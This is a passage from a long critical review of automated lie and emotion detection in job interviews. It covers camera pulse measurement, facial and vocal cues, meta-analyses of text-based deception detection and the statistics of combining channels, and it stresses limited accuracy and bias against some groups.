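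The teams could then retrain their systems before freezing them for a test on PhysDrive, which contains recordings of 48 people driving real cars around Guangzhou. Some drove at noon and others at dusk, in rain or at night, and all drove both with and without conversation. The lowest average error was now 10.61 bpm, with a correlation of 0.26. The team that had won on MMPD came last, with an error of 17.75 bpm and a correlation of 0.04, so its readings barely tracked the drivers' heart rates. If the drivers' true rates had a standard deviation of 12 bpm, which is only a guess, answering with their average every time would have given an error of about 9.6 bpm, lower than that of any of the three teams.

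A moving car is a harsher setting than an office, but a candidate at home may also have changing light, for example from a window on a cloudy day. In *Design, Implementation and Evaluation of a Real-Time Remote Photoplethysmography (rPPG) Acquisition System* (2025), errors on one dataset were higher in natural light than in studio light. On another dataset, errors were lowest at rest and highest during exercise in a gym.

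Interviewees have to talk, and talking moves the face. Le, Huynh and Tran (2026), in *SKIA*, blanked out the lower 30% of the face, where the mouth and jaw move, and CHROM's average heart-rate error fell from 33.5 to 23.4 bpm. Their neural network, which used both the whole and the masked face, had an error of 3.73 bpm on ten test subjects. Masking is a sensible idea, but the original error of 33.5 bpm is suspiciously high. Mishra ran CHROM on the same dataset with ten-second windows and got an error of 1.9 bpm, so much of the improvement may come from repairing a weak set-up. Le and colleagues also acknowledge that the dataset wasn't designed to study speech. *SkinMap* (2025) offers some independent support for masking. It leaves out the mouth, eyes and hair, uses skin from anywhere on the body, and still captures the heartbeat when people talk or turn their heads.

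Green light carries most of the pulse signal, and melanin absorbs it strongly, so the pulse is harder for a camera to measure in darker skin. Researchers sometimes avoid this problem by excluding people with darker skin. One online experiment in *Validity and Reliability of the Heart Rate Matching Task* included only white participants for this reason, yet only 94 of 149 people remained after the researchers removed poor webcam recordings and careless answers. *Validation of web-based remote photoplethysmography for heart rate measurement* found strong overall agreement with an ECG, but it also had no darker-skinned participants.

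More varied training data may narrow the gap. In *A Skin-Tone-Aware Dual-Representation Remote Photoplethysmography Framework for Contactless Respiratory Rate Estimation* (2026), a system trained on combined datasets estimated breathing rate about as well for the darkest skin group as for others. Developers who want to check their own systems have to record skin tone accurately at the start, because Mishra found that nobody can recover it reliably from uncalibrated video.

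Worn optical sensors have a similar weakness, but mainly during exercise. When people exercised hard, the wrist monitors mentioned earlier had an average error of 16.5 bpm on dark skin and 3.5 bpm on light skin. At rest, the errors were 3.0 and 2.3 bpm. Interviewees are seated, so a developer who needs the pulse would do better with a wristband or finger clip than with a webcam. A worn sensor also makes the measurement obvious to the interviewee, whereas rPPG can extract a pulse from a recording she made for another purpose.

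### Using skin conductance to train a camera

Sweating is harder to measure from a distance than the pulse is, so Jiang and colleagues used a skin conductance sensor only during training, hoping that a system could learn from it and later work without it.

In one study, 130 university students each secretly chose a number from 1 to 10. A recorded voice asked about all ten numbers in random order, then asked about them all again. The students denied choosing each number, so 2 of each person's 20 answers were lies. A camera filmed the face and upper body, a wireless microphone recorded the voice, and a worn device recorded skin conductance and pulse.

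The researchers trained a network, the teacher, to spot the lies from skin conductance. They then froze it and trained a second network, the student, on video alone or sound alone. The student was a copy of the system from *GenLie* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which was designed to find brief signs of lying while ignoring differences between individuals.

In ordinary training, a network learns only from the correct answers. Here the student was also trained to match the teacher's internal representation of each response and the evidence the teacher assigned to each of the ten numbers. That evidence holds more information than the correct number alone. For example, if the teacher rated 7 as most likely and 3 as a close second, the student learned to reproduce both ratings.

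This can backfire, because faces and skin conductance behave very differently and the student may copy patterns that are useless in video. Jiang and colleagues therefore measured the gap between the two networks throughout training and used it to decide whether the student should match the representation or the ratings first. They gradually increased the weight of each. The student needs no skin conductance data once training ends.

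| Measure | Video, no teacher | Video, with teacher | Sound, no teacher | Sound, with teacher | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden number ranked first | 26.8% | 32.3% | 29.9% | 35.3% | 10% (guessing) |
| Hidden number in top two | 35.3% | 40.1% | 39.8% | 43.8% | 20% (guessing) |
| AUC for single answers | 0.544 | 0.546 | 0.561 | 0.599 | 0.5 (guessing) |
| F1 for single answers | 0.162 | 0.167 | 0.181 | 0.201 | 0.18 (calling every answer a lie) |

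The teacher helped only a little. The gain of 5.5 percentage points is about 7 people out of 130, and the results varied by a similar amount when the researchers repeated the training with different random starts. In one analysis of the sound version, the teacher's guidance corrected the network's guesses for 20 people but made 13 correct guesses wrong. On video, all nine rival teaching methods ranked the hidden number first less often than the network with no teacher.

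For single answers, the video version was hardly better than guessing, and its F1 was lower than that of a rule that calls every answer a lie. Finding the number is probably easier because the system can compare all of one person's denials, which removes many differences between people. The 10% baseline may also be too low because people choose some numbers more often than others. A system that could tell which number a question was about might score higher by favoring the popular ones.

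The main comparison leaves out the teacher's own score, but research on similar procedures suggests how much a developer loses by removing the sensor. The students took a guilty knowledge test, also called a concealed information test, which compares a person's response to one critical item with their responses to similar, irrelevant ones. *Current Research and Potential Applications of the Concealed Information Test* cites a meta-analysis of 80 laboratory studies with 5,198 participants, in which skin conductance had an average effect size of 1.55 standard deviations overall and 2.1 in mock crimes.

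A later meta-analysis, cited in *Frequent Countermeasure Usage by Narcissistic Examinees in the Concealed Information Test*, also gives 1.55 for skin conductance, with 1.11 for breathing and 0.89 for heart rate. If the measurements are normally distributed, these correspond to AUCs of about 0.86, 0.78 and 0.74. They describe whole tests with several questions, so they aren't directly comparable with the single-answer figures from MuDD, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that the camera misses most of the information in skin conductance.

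rPPG is unlikely to make up for this. The heart-rate sign in these tests is a slowing of the heart, and an error of several beats per minute could easily hide it.

Skin conductance doesn't work equally well on everyone. In *The effect of age-related decline in physiological activity*, 9 of 28 participants showed no skin response in at least one condition. Among the other 19, the effect size was only 0.63.

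### Recognition, arousal and lying

Concealed information tests detect recognition rather than lying. *Combining Blink, Pupil, and Response Time Measures in a Concealed Knowledge Test* makes this distinction explicitly and cites an average hit rate of 83%, with 4% false alarms. In *The concealed information test with a continuously moving stimulus*, Wolsink, Meijer and colleagues (2024) showed 81 people a map with a dot travelling across it. When the dot passed the site of a fictional terrorist attack, participants who knew the location breathed more shallowly and their skin conductance rose, without any question about their honesty. Uninformed participants showed no such change.

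False alarms are rare because an innocent person has no reason to react to one item more than another. An open interview lacks this safeguard. If a recruiter asks a candidate why she left her last job, there are no equivalent questions to compare her reaction with, so an honest candidate who finds the subject painful may look like a liar.

MuDD is very different from an interview in other ways too. Its students had little to lose if they were caught, answered a recorded voice, and denied numbers that had meant nothing to them an hour earlier. Police can build a proper test of this kind if they have kept a detail of the crime secret, such as which piece of jewellery the thief took, but a recruiter asking about someone's motives has no such detail.

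## Measuring the face, the voice and the words

Software has to turn pictures and sound into numbers before a system can judge an answer. Suppose a candidate takes ten seconds to explain why she left her last job: "I left in March. The project they hired me for had ended, and, um, I wanted a job where I'd manage people." The table gives invented measurements of this answer.

| Seconds | Words | Voice | Face |
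|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0–1.6 | I left in March. | Pitch 205 Hz, 2.5 words a second | Eyes on the screen |
| 1.6–3.0 | None | Pause | Brows drawn together (action unit 4), eyes down, one blink |
| 3.0–6.2 | The project they hired me for had ended, | Pitch 208 Hz, 2.5 words a second | Eyes on the screen |
| 6.2–10.0 | and, um, I wanted a job where I'd manage people. | Pitch 221 Hz, 2.6 words a second | Lip corners raised (action unit 12), two blinks |

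The channels produce measurements at very different rates. Video at 30 frames a second gives 300 frames of this answer. Audio software typically measures about 25 milliseconds of sound at a time and starts a new measurement every 10 milliseconds, which gives about 1,000 measurements. The transcript has only 22 words.

The developer puts the face, voice and word data on a shared timeline. A program called a forced aligner matches the transcript to the sound and gives each word a start and end time. The system can then average the face and voice measurements within each word, or within windows of equal length. Small timing errors matter most for brief events. If the sound lags the picture by a fifth of a second, a frown that began in the pause after a word may seem to have begun during the word.

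Many systems keep only part of this material. *Multi-source Multimodal Progressive Domain Adaption for Audio-Visual Deception Detection* (Lin, Mai and colleagues, 2025) describes the runner-up in the 2025 deception competition. The system uses no transcript. It turns the sound of each clip into a single image and keeps 32 pictures of the face. From 64 pictures it also extracts 35 action-unit values, 8 gaze values and 7 values for the person's expression and how aroused and positive they look.

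*ThinkDeception* (Song, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses time stamps to explain a verdict. In one example, the system treats brow movements between 0.8 and 2.0 seconds as a sign of stress, and calls a smile fake because the cheeks did not rise. A reviewer can easily check whether the brows moved then, but the interpretation is much less secure, since most of the winning judo fighters described earlier did not produce the cheek-raising smile either.

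### Movements of the face

*OpenFace 3.0* (Hu, Mathur and colleagues, 2025) describes free software that finds the face in each picture and marks points around the eyes, nose, mouth and jaw. The software combines these points with a numerical description of the face from a network first trained to recognise people. From this it estimates the action units, the direction of each eye and one of eight emotion labels. This takes 38 milliseconds per picture on a computer without a graphics card, or about 11 seconds for the candidate's answer. Blinks are simpler to find, because the distance between the eyelids drops for a fraction of a second.

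Action units are harder to measure. The version of OpenFace 3.0 with the most accurate gaze readings had an F1 of 0.59 on two standard collections. That could mean, for example, that it misses about four in ten movements and that about four in ten of its detections are wrong. According to *Discrete Facial Encoding* (2025), even the best detectors average about 0.7 and often do substantially worse on new kinds of recordings.

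The average gaze error was 2.6 degrees for people using laptops and 10.6 degrees on a harder collection with heads turned in every direction. For someone sitting 60 centimetres from a screen, these errors are about 3 and 11 centimetres on the screen. With the smaller error, one can tell that the candidate looked away from the interviewer's face, but not whether she was reading notes, thinking or embarrassed.

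The software's emotion label matched the human label on 60% of test photographs. Its accuracy fell only slightly as the head turned, from 60.2% on faces within 15 degrees of the camera to 58.6% on those turned more than 45 degrees. The accuracy of a specialised competing system fell from 62.7% to 57.4%. Lighting and resolution also differ between collections, and shadow can hide the small changes in skin and outline that the software needs.

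Many of the photographs behind these labels may also be posed. OpenFace 3.0 learned emotions from AffectNet, a large collection of pictures from the internet. In *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias*, Khan and Stinson (2025) sampled 761 pictures from AffectNet and a similar collection and judged 40.9% of them posed. One of their criteria was a smile without raised cheeks, which is doubtful evidence of posing, but they also counted pictures of film actors and studio portraits as posed.

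They then ran two emotion models on photographs of people from seven apparent ethnic groups. Among the white people whom the models labelled angry, sad, contemptuous or disgusted, 23.4% were smiling. The figure was 33.0% for Black people and 37.7% for Southeast Asian people. The gap could arise partly because some groups smiled more often in the photographs, but it could also arise because the models read some groups' smiles less well. *Gender Fairness of Machine Learning Algorithms for Pain Detection* (2025) notes that researchers have also found gender and ethnic differences in the detection of action units. Culture would be a problem even with perfect measurement, because people in some countries show the same feeling less strongly.

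The face is linked even more weakly to lying than to feeling, though some researchers think the field has been looking for the wrong signs. In *Microexpressions Are Not the Best Way to Catch a Liar*, Burgoon (2018) proposes looking for a lack of movement. On this theory, a liar with a lot to lose freezes at first, then looks stiff from trying too hard to seem relaxed. Burgoon cites studies in which people regularly blinked less while lying. In one experiment, 8 of 10 facial movements varied less in guilty participants when they saw the critical item.

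But that experiment was a concealed information test, so it may have detected recognition rather than lying. In another such test, facial measurements classified fewer than 56% of people correctly. Burgoon also expects people to be less stiff when they have had time to plan, as most job candidates have.

*Artificial Intelligence can Recognize Whether a Job Applicant is Selling and/or Lying* (Suen, Hung and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results from real interviews with 121 applicants to a Taiwanese company, who each answered five questions on video. Software tracked 468 points on the face 30 times a second, and a network looked for patterns in how they moved. After the interview, applicants told the researchers in confidence how far they had promoted themselves honestly and how far they had invented or hidden things. The models explained 91% of the variation in the honest tactics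 and 84% in the deceptive ones, and their scores correlated more strongly with the self-reports than human interviewers' ratings did.

These figures are hard to believe. Explaining 84% of the variation implies a correlation of about 0.92 between the scores predicted from the face and the questionnaire scores. When people fill in a short questionnaire twice, their two sets of scores often correlate less strongly than that. A deep network can also easily learn chance patterns from only 121 people, so another team needs to replicate the result on new applicants. Even if it held up, the score would describe a whole interview of 12 to 15 minutes, so a recruiter couldn't use it to tell which answers were false.

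### Micro-expressions

A micro-expression is a facial expression that lasts less than half a second, or a fifth of a second in stricter definitions, and supposedly appears when someone hides an emotion. Researchers discovered micro-expressions more than fifty years ago by watching films of psychotherapy in slow motion, and the psychologist Paul Ekman later made them famous as clues to lying. Engineers often take the idea for granted. *Apex-Centered Spatio-Temporal Rank Pooling and Gradient Attention for Micro-Expression Recognition* (2025), for instance, asserts that these movements reveal genuine emotions and help to detect deception.

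The early evidence for micro-expressions was thin. In a well-known study, nursing students hid their reactions to a film of amputations and burns in one condition and honestly described a pleasant film in another. Untrained observers couldn't tell the difference, and *Four Misconceptions About Nonverbal Communication* points out that researchers proposed micro-expressions as an explanation after the fact.

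Micro-expressions are also rare. Burgoon cites a study of about 700 genuine and false expressions, only 2% of which were micro-expressions. In another study, researchers analysed televised pleas for the return of missing relatives, some made by people later convicted of killing them. They found six micro-expressions among the liars and eight among the honest pleaders.

Matsumoto and Hwang (2018) obtained a more favourable result in *Microexpressions Differentiate Truths From Lies About Future Malicious Intent*. They assigned 77 people either to steal a $100 cheque or only to look at it, and a guard questioned them beforehand. Participants could earn up to $80 extra if every interviewer believed them. Two experts who didn't know who was lying coded each expression and how long it lasted. The researchers then compared answers to the three questions on which the thieves had to lie.

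Expressions lasting up to 0.3 seconds did not distinguish liars from truth-tellers. With a limit of 0.4 seconds, 12 of 40 liars and none of 36 truth-tellers showed a negative expression, which classified 63.2% of people correctly, compared with 53% if everyone had been called a liar. With a limit of 0.5 seconds, 19 liars and 3 truth-tellers did, and 68.4% of people were classified correctly.

The result suggests that brief negative expressions carry some information about lying, at least in this situation. But about half the liars showed none. None of the truth-tellers did either, but with only 36 of them, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 8%. The researchers tried several time limits and merged five emotions because each was rare. They call the study exploratory and ask for a larger replication with a plan fixed in advance. Hwang also works at Humintell, a company that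 sells training in reading faces.

*Catching a Liar Through Facial Expression of Fear* measured how long speakers stretched their lips sideways, a movement associated with fear. The median stretch lasted 0.27 seconds in lying clips and 0.40 seconds in truthful ones. Nearly a third of the stretches in lying clips lasted 0.2 seconds or less, but so did a fifth of those in truthful clips. If both kinds of clip contained equally many stretches, one that short would come from a lying clip only about three times in five.

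A camera can also miss brief expressions. An expression that lasts a fifth of a second appears in six pictures at 30 pictures a second, but in only one or two if the system keeps 64 evenly spaced pictures from a ten-second answer.

Matsumoto and Wilson (2023), in *Behavioral Indicators of Deception and Associated Mental States*, object to sweeping claims that nonverbal behaviour reveals nothing about deception, and argue that later studies have found useful signs. They may be right about nonverbal behaviour as a whole, but that would not make micro-expressions a practical test. In Scientific American's *Humans Are Pretty Lousy Lie Detectors*, the deception researcher Maria Hartwig calls claims of high accuracy "simply implausible". Results from airports don't support using micro-expressions either. US officers trained to look for them made 61,000 referrals in 2011 and 2012, and according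 to Burgoon only 0.6% led to an arrest.

### Pitch, pauses and learned sounds

Pitch is the rate at which the vocal folds vibrate, in vibrations per second, or hertz (Hz). Software often estimates it by comparing a short stretch of sound with a delayed copy of itself. If the two match best at a delay of 5 milliseconds, the pitch is 200 Hz. Pauses are stretches where the loudness stays below a threshold, perhaps for a quarter of a second or longer. Speech rate is the number of words or syllables spoken per unit of time.

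Newer systems also use learned features. A network such as Whisper, trained on a huge amount of speech, turns each fiftieth of a second of audio into a long list of numbers. These numbers can capture a tremor or a change of tone that no hand-written formula measures. They also contain information about the words and the speaker's identity, so a "vocal" score may partly depend on what the candidate said or who she is.

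The voice is a better guide to arousal than to the particular emotion. People tend to speak louder and at a higher pitch when they are excited, whether from anger or delight. The 2003 review of cues to deception found a slight tension in liars' voices, which is probably a sign of arousal too.

Recording conditions and illness can produce similar changes. A cheap microphone or a noisy room hides quiet sounds, and automatic volume control flattens differences in loudness. A cold can make the voice lower and rougher for a week. An interviewer who compares two recordings of the same person may mistake any of these effects for a change of mood.

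Accuracy also depends on who is speaking. *Modeling speech emotion with label variance and analyzing performance across speakers* (2025) reports that an emotion model scored 28.6 for women and 44.8 for men on one test set, and 45.8 and 50.4 on another. The training recordings contained more men, which probably explains part of the gap. *CO-VADA* (2025) cites research in which an emotion model did better on women, so a developer can't predict which group a model will do worse on and has to measure its accuracy for both.

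*CO-VADA* also reports that speech systems make more errors with some accents and dialects, and with children's and older people's voices. *How to Explore Biases in Speech Emotion AI with Users?* (2025) suggests that older adults and people from some cultures may express emotion more subtly, which would make them harder for a model to read. In its experiment, teenagers and people over 55 acted out emotions in their native Danish and in English. Acted emotion is a limited test, but the comparison is relevant to any company that interviews people in a second language.

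### From a transcript to a score

There are several ways to turn a transcript into numbers. The simplest is to count words from fixed lists, such as pronouns or words about feelings. The candidate used "I", "me" or "I'd" four times in 22 words, or 18%. A system can also count every word and give more weight to unusual ones. A language model can instead turn the whole passage into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers that is similar for passages with similar meanings. Unlike word counts, embeddings are hard to explain to a candidate.

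Words say a good deal about emotion when people name their feelings, but job candidates rarely announce that they are angry. For deception, the usual cues are the amount of detail and whether anyone could check it. Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026), in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, convert earlier results into accuracy with a simple formula:

accuracy = Φ(g ÷ 2)

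Here g is the difference between lies and truths, measured in standard deviations, and Φ gives the share of a normal distribution below a value. The formula assumes equal numbers of lies and truths. Single cues from word lists have an average g of 0.26, which gives an accuracy of 55.2%. Checkable details have a g of 0.49, which gives 59.7%.

Transcription errors affect all these methods. If the software transcribes "had ended" as "hadn't ended", the candidate seems to have left in the middle of the project. Many transcription programs also delete "um", repetitions and corrections to make the text readable, although the 2003 review found that liars correct themselves less often.

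Loconte and colleagues cite evidence that some signs of deception do not carry over from one language to another. People choose different words in a second language, and an honest speaker may give less detail than she would in her own. A liar, by contrast, can rehearse details or borrow them from a real event, so a false answer may contain many true and checkable statements.

### Twenty-five years of results from text

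Loconte and colleagues produced the largest review of lie detection from words. They found 289 reports describing 6,136 models, and pooled the accuracy of 3,653 models tested on 97 datasets. The average accuracy, adjusted to equal numbers of lies and truths, was 74.4% (95% confidence interval 71.2% to 77.4%). This is well above the 54% that people achieve unaided.

The studies behind the average are often weak. Only 12.46% of reports used statements that researchers could fully verify, such as descriptions of an object or a video. In another 38.06%, researchers told participants to lie or tell the truth but could not check what they said. In 25.95%, researchers inferred the truth from other sources, such as a court's decision or raters' impressions.

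The material also has little in common with an interview. About 42% of reports studied fake reviews, and 82% used English. A quarter of all reports used the same family of review datasets, in which genuine reviews came from TripAdvisor and paid online workers wrote the fake ones. A model can score well on these datasets by distinguishing customers from paid writers.

Loconte and colleagues then estimated how accuracy varied with each choice, holding the others constant. The table gives some of their estimates, which are higher than 74.4% at least partly because they include datasets with unequal numbers of lies and truths.

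| Choice | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|
| Experiment conducted in person | 62.0% |
| Experiment conducted online | 80.5% |
| Truth verifiable | 82.2% |
| Truth set by instructions but not verifiable | 87.9% |
| Truth inferred from a plausible sign, such as a verdict | 77.0% |
| Simple statistical models | 79.9% |
| Transformer models, such as BERT | 83.4% |
| Large language models | 78.7% |
| Testing within one dataset | 81.1% |
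| Testing on a different dataset | 76.4% |

The 62.0% for in-person experiments is probably the most relevant figure for interviews, but its interval is wide, from 45.4% to 75.6%, and includes the result expected from guessing. Online studies may do better because they can collect much more training data.

Large language models, which researchers mostly gave instructions without training them on examples of lies, did 1.2 percentage points worse than simple statistical methods. Transformer models, which researchers usually trained for the task, did 3.5 points better than the simple methods. Replacing word counts with embeddings added only 1.5 points and made the scores hard to explain.

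Only 23.96% of models were tested on independent data, and testing on a different dataset lowered estimated accuracy by 4.7 points. When 90% of statements belonged to one class, either lies or truths, the models averaged 83.6% accuracy, below the 90% they would have achieved by always choosing the larger class.

For studies with the least reliable labels, this analysis estimates an accuracy of 12.8%, which is far below guessing and shows the limits of the analysis. Loconte and colleagues warn that nearly all these studies used material found online, so the analysis can't separate the effect of the labels from that of the source. The smaller differences in the table deserve some caution for the same reason.

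### Whether 75% is a ceiling

Loconte and colleagues conclude that lie-detection accuracy has reached a ceiling of 70–75% and that current research practices are unlikely to raise it. Their best argument is that very different methods give similar figures. Trained people who score statements by hand, using lists of features typical of true memories, reach about 70%, and interviewers who make lying mentally harder reach 71%. Twenty-five years of better software have not raised average accuracy far above these figures.

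The pooled figure, though, is an average across good and bad models, easy and hard tasks, and reliable and unreliable labels, so it doesn't show the highest accuracy possible. Wrong labels can also hide progress. If one label in ten is wrong at random, a system that is right about 80% of statements will appear to be right about only 74%. If there is a real limit on what words reveal, accuracy on a large dataset with verified labels should stop rising even with better models, but few such datasets exist.

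The evidence on language models is also limited. Only 12 reports in the pooled analysis used them, and the search covered studies published up to the end of 2025, so it excluded the much stronger models of 2026. These might do better, especially if trained on verified lies, but they might not, because a well-prepared lie may contain no sign that it is false.

Some of the published accuracy figures may also be too high. The pooled analysis left out 1,491 models whose reports gave no accuracy figure, and Loconte and colleagues could not test statistically whether disappointing results had gone unpublished. The range of 70–75% therefore fairly describes typical published results for text, but it doesn't establish the limit of what is possible, and a developer shouldn't promise it for spoken interviews.

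### Disabled and neurodivergent interviewees

Some people's speech is difficult for the software to measure. In dysarthria, weak or poorly coordinated muscles make speech unclear, and *CO-VADA* reports that speech systems perform significantly worse on it. Errors in the transcript then lead to wrong word counts and wrong times for aligning the face with the words.

In other cases the measurement is correct but the usual interpretation is wrong. Parkinson's disease can stiffen the face, which a system built on Burgoon's theory might count as a sign of lying. A person who stammers may pause often and repeat words, and in their report on the 2025 competition, Lin and colleagues list repeated words among the behaviours of liars. Many autistic people make little eye contact or speak with an unusual rhythm. Penalising them for looking away would be especially hard to defend, since eye contact is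 nearly useless as a cue to lying.

Comparing each person with her own earlier answers would reduce errors caused by a constant trait, such as a stiff face, but would help less with a stammer that gets worse under pressure. Developers can find these errors only by testing on disabled people and reporting the results for that group separately, because errors in a small group hardly affect the overall accuracy.

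## Combining the channels and what the combination adds

A system that measures the face, the voice and the words has to combine the measurements into one score. That score can be more accurate than the best single channel, equally accurate, or less accurate, depending on how the developer combines the channels, how much each one reveals by itself, and how much their information overlaps.

### Three ways to join the same evidence

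Suppose a system has to estimate how likely the candidate from the earlier example is to be lying when she explains why she left her last job. She says "I left in March", pauses with her brows drawn together, and then says that the project had ended.

Early fusion puts the measurements from every channel into one row. The row might hold a pause of 1.4 seconds, a pitch rise of 16 Hz, one brow movement and two details that an employer could check. A single model computes the score from the whole row, so it can learn that a frown during a pause usually means the speaker is thinking, while a frown in mid-sentence may mean something else.

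*A Baseline Multimodal Approach to Emotion Recognition in Conversations* (2026) lists two drawbacks of early fusion: the channels have to be aligned in time, and the combined row of measurements can become very long. In *Deception Detection in Dyadic Exchanges Using Multimodal Machine Learning*, Samuels, Rugolon and colleagues (2025) had 66,105 sound measurements per person but only 19,739 video measurements. They had to compress each set to 10,000 before joining them, which lost some detail from both. A model can also easily find chance patterns in a long row when it has only a few dozen people to learn from.

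In late fusion, each channel has its own model, and the system combines the models' outputs. Suppose the face model gives an answer a deception score of 0.70, the voice model 0.60 and the word model 0.30. The plain average is 0.53, so a system with a threshold of 0.50 would classify the answer as deceptive. If the developer trusts the word model more and sets the weights to 0.5 for words, 0.3 for voice and 0.2 for face, the score falls to 0.47 and the system classifies the answer as truthful. Some developers train a small extra model to choose the weights.

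According to *Foundation of Affective Computing and Interaction* (2025), late fusion processes each channel independently and limits the damage when one of them is wrong. But because the separate models pass on only their conclusions, the system loses information about how the channels line up in time, such as whether a frown happened during a pause.

Intermediate fusion combines the channels partway through processing. A network learns to turn each channel into a representation, a list of numbers that summarises the channel's useful information, and then combines the representations. Many systems do this with attention, a calculation that sets how much weight each piece of evidence gets. *Enhancing Multimodal Emotion Recognition via Multi-Feature Encoding and Attention-Based Fusion* (2026) describes a system that combines face and voice this way.

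In the example, the network might compare the words "had ended" with three moments in the video. It could give the frown a relevance of 2, the steady gaze 1 and the later smile 0. The usual formula raises e (about 2.72) to the power of each value and divides each result by their total, which gives weights of 67%, 24% and 9%. The frown then contributes most of the facial information that the system combines with those words.

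This method keeps the links between channels that late fusion discards, and each channel can still have a network suited to it. But such networks have many more parameters and need more data. Samuels and colleagues ruled the method out because they had recordings of only 22 conversations.

### Missing and noisy channels

If the candidate's camera fails, a late-fusion system can leave out the face and rescale the other weights. The score becomes (0.5 × 0.30 + 0.3 × 0.60) ÷ 0.8, or 0.41. An early-fusion system has to fill the gap in its input row. If the software enters zero for brow movements, the model treats the candidate as someone who did not frown. Entering the average from the training data is safer, but the score still depends partly on a value that nobody measured. A network with intermediate fusion can handle the missing channel if its developers hid channels at random during training.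 Otherwise, it may give weight to the blank image.

A noisy channel can do more harm than a missing one because the system may not detect the noise. A face model can return a score of 0.70 for either a dark, blurred picture or a clear one, and a plain average counts both equally. Late fusion handles noise better when each model also outputs a confidence score, because the system can then give less weight to uncertain results. With early fusion, one bad measurement can change how the model uses all the others.

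These failures are common in real recordings. When Şen and colleagues ran automatic software on their 121 trial clips, it found no face in four and recognised no speech in ten. The transcripts had a word error rate of 60%.

Combining channels is therefore useful even when it hardly improves accuracy. D’Mello and Kory (2015), in *A Review and Meta-Analysis of Multimodal Affect Detection Systems*, point out that a voice system can do almost nothing while a person is silent, and that software can't follow a face that is turned away or covered. A system with both can keep working when one is unavailable. In hiring, though, the system may then judge a candidate with a poor webcam on different evidence from other candidates, so a recruiter needs to know which channels contributed to each score.

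### How weak cues add up

The case for combining channels is partly statistical. Suppose a researcher measures k cues and scales each to have a standard deviation of 1 among liars and 1 among truth-tellers. Liars average d higher than truth-tellers on every cue, and any two cues have a correlation of r within each group.

The researcher adds the k measurements together. The average totals of liars and truth-tellers then differ by k × d. The variance of the total is k, one unit for each cue, plus r for each of the k(k − 1) ordered pairs of cues. Dividing the difference by the standard deviation gives the effect size of the combination:

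D = kd ÷ √(k + k(k − 1)r) = d × √(k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r))

If half the statements are lies, the best threshold is midway between the two averages, D ÷ 2 from each. The share of correct verdicts is then Φ(D ÷ 2), the formula that Loconte and colleagues used for single verbal cues. The table shows the results when every cue has an effect of 0.5.

| Number of cues | Correlation between cues | Combined effect | Accuracy |
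|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 0.50 | 60% |
| 3 | 0 | 0.87 | 67% |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.68 | 63% |
| 10 | 0 | 1.58 | 79% |
| 10 | 0.3 | 0.82 | 66% |
| Unlimited | 0.3 | 0.91 | 68% |

Combining independent cues helps because their errors partly cancel out. A truthful candidate may happen to pause for a long time, but she is unlikely to also frown and leave out details by chance. Correlated cues share their errors. If she is nervous, her voice may tighten, her face may stiffen and her sentences may get shorter at once. Counting these as three separate signs of lying exaggerates the evidence against her. With a correlation of 0.3, even an unlimited number of such cues could not raise accuracy above 68%.

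Medical researchers have the same problem when they combine blood tests. *Prospects for developing an accurate diagnostic biomarker panel for low prevalence cancers* models a panel of 40 markers, each of which detects 32% of cancers. If the markers were independent, the panel would detect at least 99% of cancers while correctly clearing 99% of healthy people. An average correlation of 0.05 between markers reduces detection to 94%, and 0.15 reduces it to 84%.

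### When a second channel adds nothing

Real channels are seldom equally informative. For two cues with effects d₁ and d₂ and correlation r, the best possible weighting gives:

D² = (d₁² + d₂² − 2rd₁d₂) ÷ (1 − r²)

Suppose the words have an effect of 0.8, the face has an effect of 0.2, and their correlation is 0.25. The numerator is 0.64 + 0.04 − 0.08, or 0.60. Dividing by 0.9375 gives 0.64, so D is 0.8, the same as the effect of the words alone. The face gives 54% accuracy by itself, but it adds nothing to the verbal score because its effect of 0.2 is what its correlation with the words would predict (0.25 × 0.8).

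The best weight for the face is therefore zero. Giving both channels equal weight lowers the effect size from 0.8 to 0.63 and accuracy from 66% to 62%. Even if the two channels were completely independent, the face would raise accuracy by only about half a percentage point.

Correlation can also be useful. With a correlation of 0.6 in the same example, the best combination has an effect of 0.87 and an accuracy of 67%. The weak cue gets a negative weight, so it corrects the other cue. A candidate's pitch during small talk can be used in the same way to correct her pitch during a difficult answer.

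All these figures assume that the measurements follow normal distributions with equal variances, that the correlations are the same for liars and truth-tellers, and that the developer knows the right weights. *Impact of correlation of predictors on discrimination of risk models* notes that in medicine the correlations can differ greatly between people with and without a disease. The same might be true of lying, which the formulas don't allow for. If face and words matched when people were honest but not when they lied, a system could detect the mismatch even if neither channel was informative alone. Early or intermediate fusion could find such a pattern, but a late-fusion system that only averages verdicts could not.

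They also leave out the error that comes from estimating the weights. A developer has to learn the weights from a limited number of people, and every extra measurement is another chance to mistake a coincidence for a pattern.

### Gains in emotion recognition

D'Mello and Kory ran the main historical test of whether combining channels helps detect emotion. They collected 90 systems from 84 articles published up to 2013 and compared each combination with the best single channel in the same study. The combination did better in 85% of systems, and the average improvement was 9.83%.

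The 9.83% improvement is a percentage of the best single channel's score, so if that channel is right 60% of the time, combining channels raises accuracy to about 66%. The median improvement was lower, at 6.60%, because a few systems reported very large gains. One system was 37% and 33% accurate on the separate channels and 71% accurate when it combined them. Another did 14.2% worse with combined channels than with its best channel alone.

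Combining channels improved systems by 12.7% on recordings of acted emotion but by only 4.59% on recordings of natural emotion, which are closer to interviews. A 4.59% improvement would raise a score of 60% to just under 63%. The gain is probably smaller for natural emotion because one channel often shows very little in ordinary conversation, whereas actors put the requested emotion into both face and voice.

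Even the smaller figure may be somewhat too high. When a study tried several kinds of fusion, D'Mello and Kory used the result from the most accurate one. For 62.2% of systems, researchers also had not clearly tested on different people from those in the training data. But choosing the best single channel after seeing the results favours that channel, which partly offsets these biases.

Newer experiments have produced mixed results. *Quality-Controlled Multimodal Emotion Recognition in Conversations with Identity-Based Transfer Learning* (2025) reports accuracy for nearly every combination of channels on two widely used datasets, MELD and IEMOCAP. MELD consists of scenes from the television comedy *Friends*, and IEMOCAP consists of conversations between actors.

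| Channels | MELD | IEMOCAP |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 58.1% | 66.2% |
| Picture | 42.3% | 52.1% |
| Picture and voice | 48.7% | 58.3% |
| Words and picture | 61.2% | 71.6% |
| Words and voice | 62.5% | 72.9% |
| All three | 64.8% | 74.3% |

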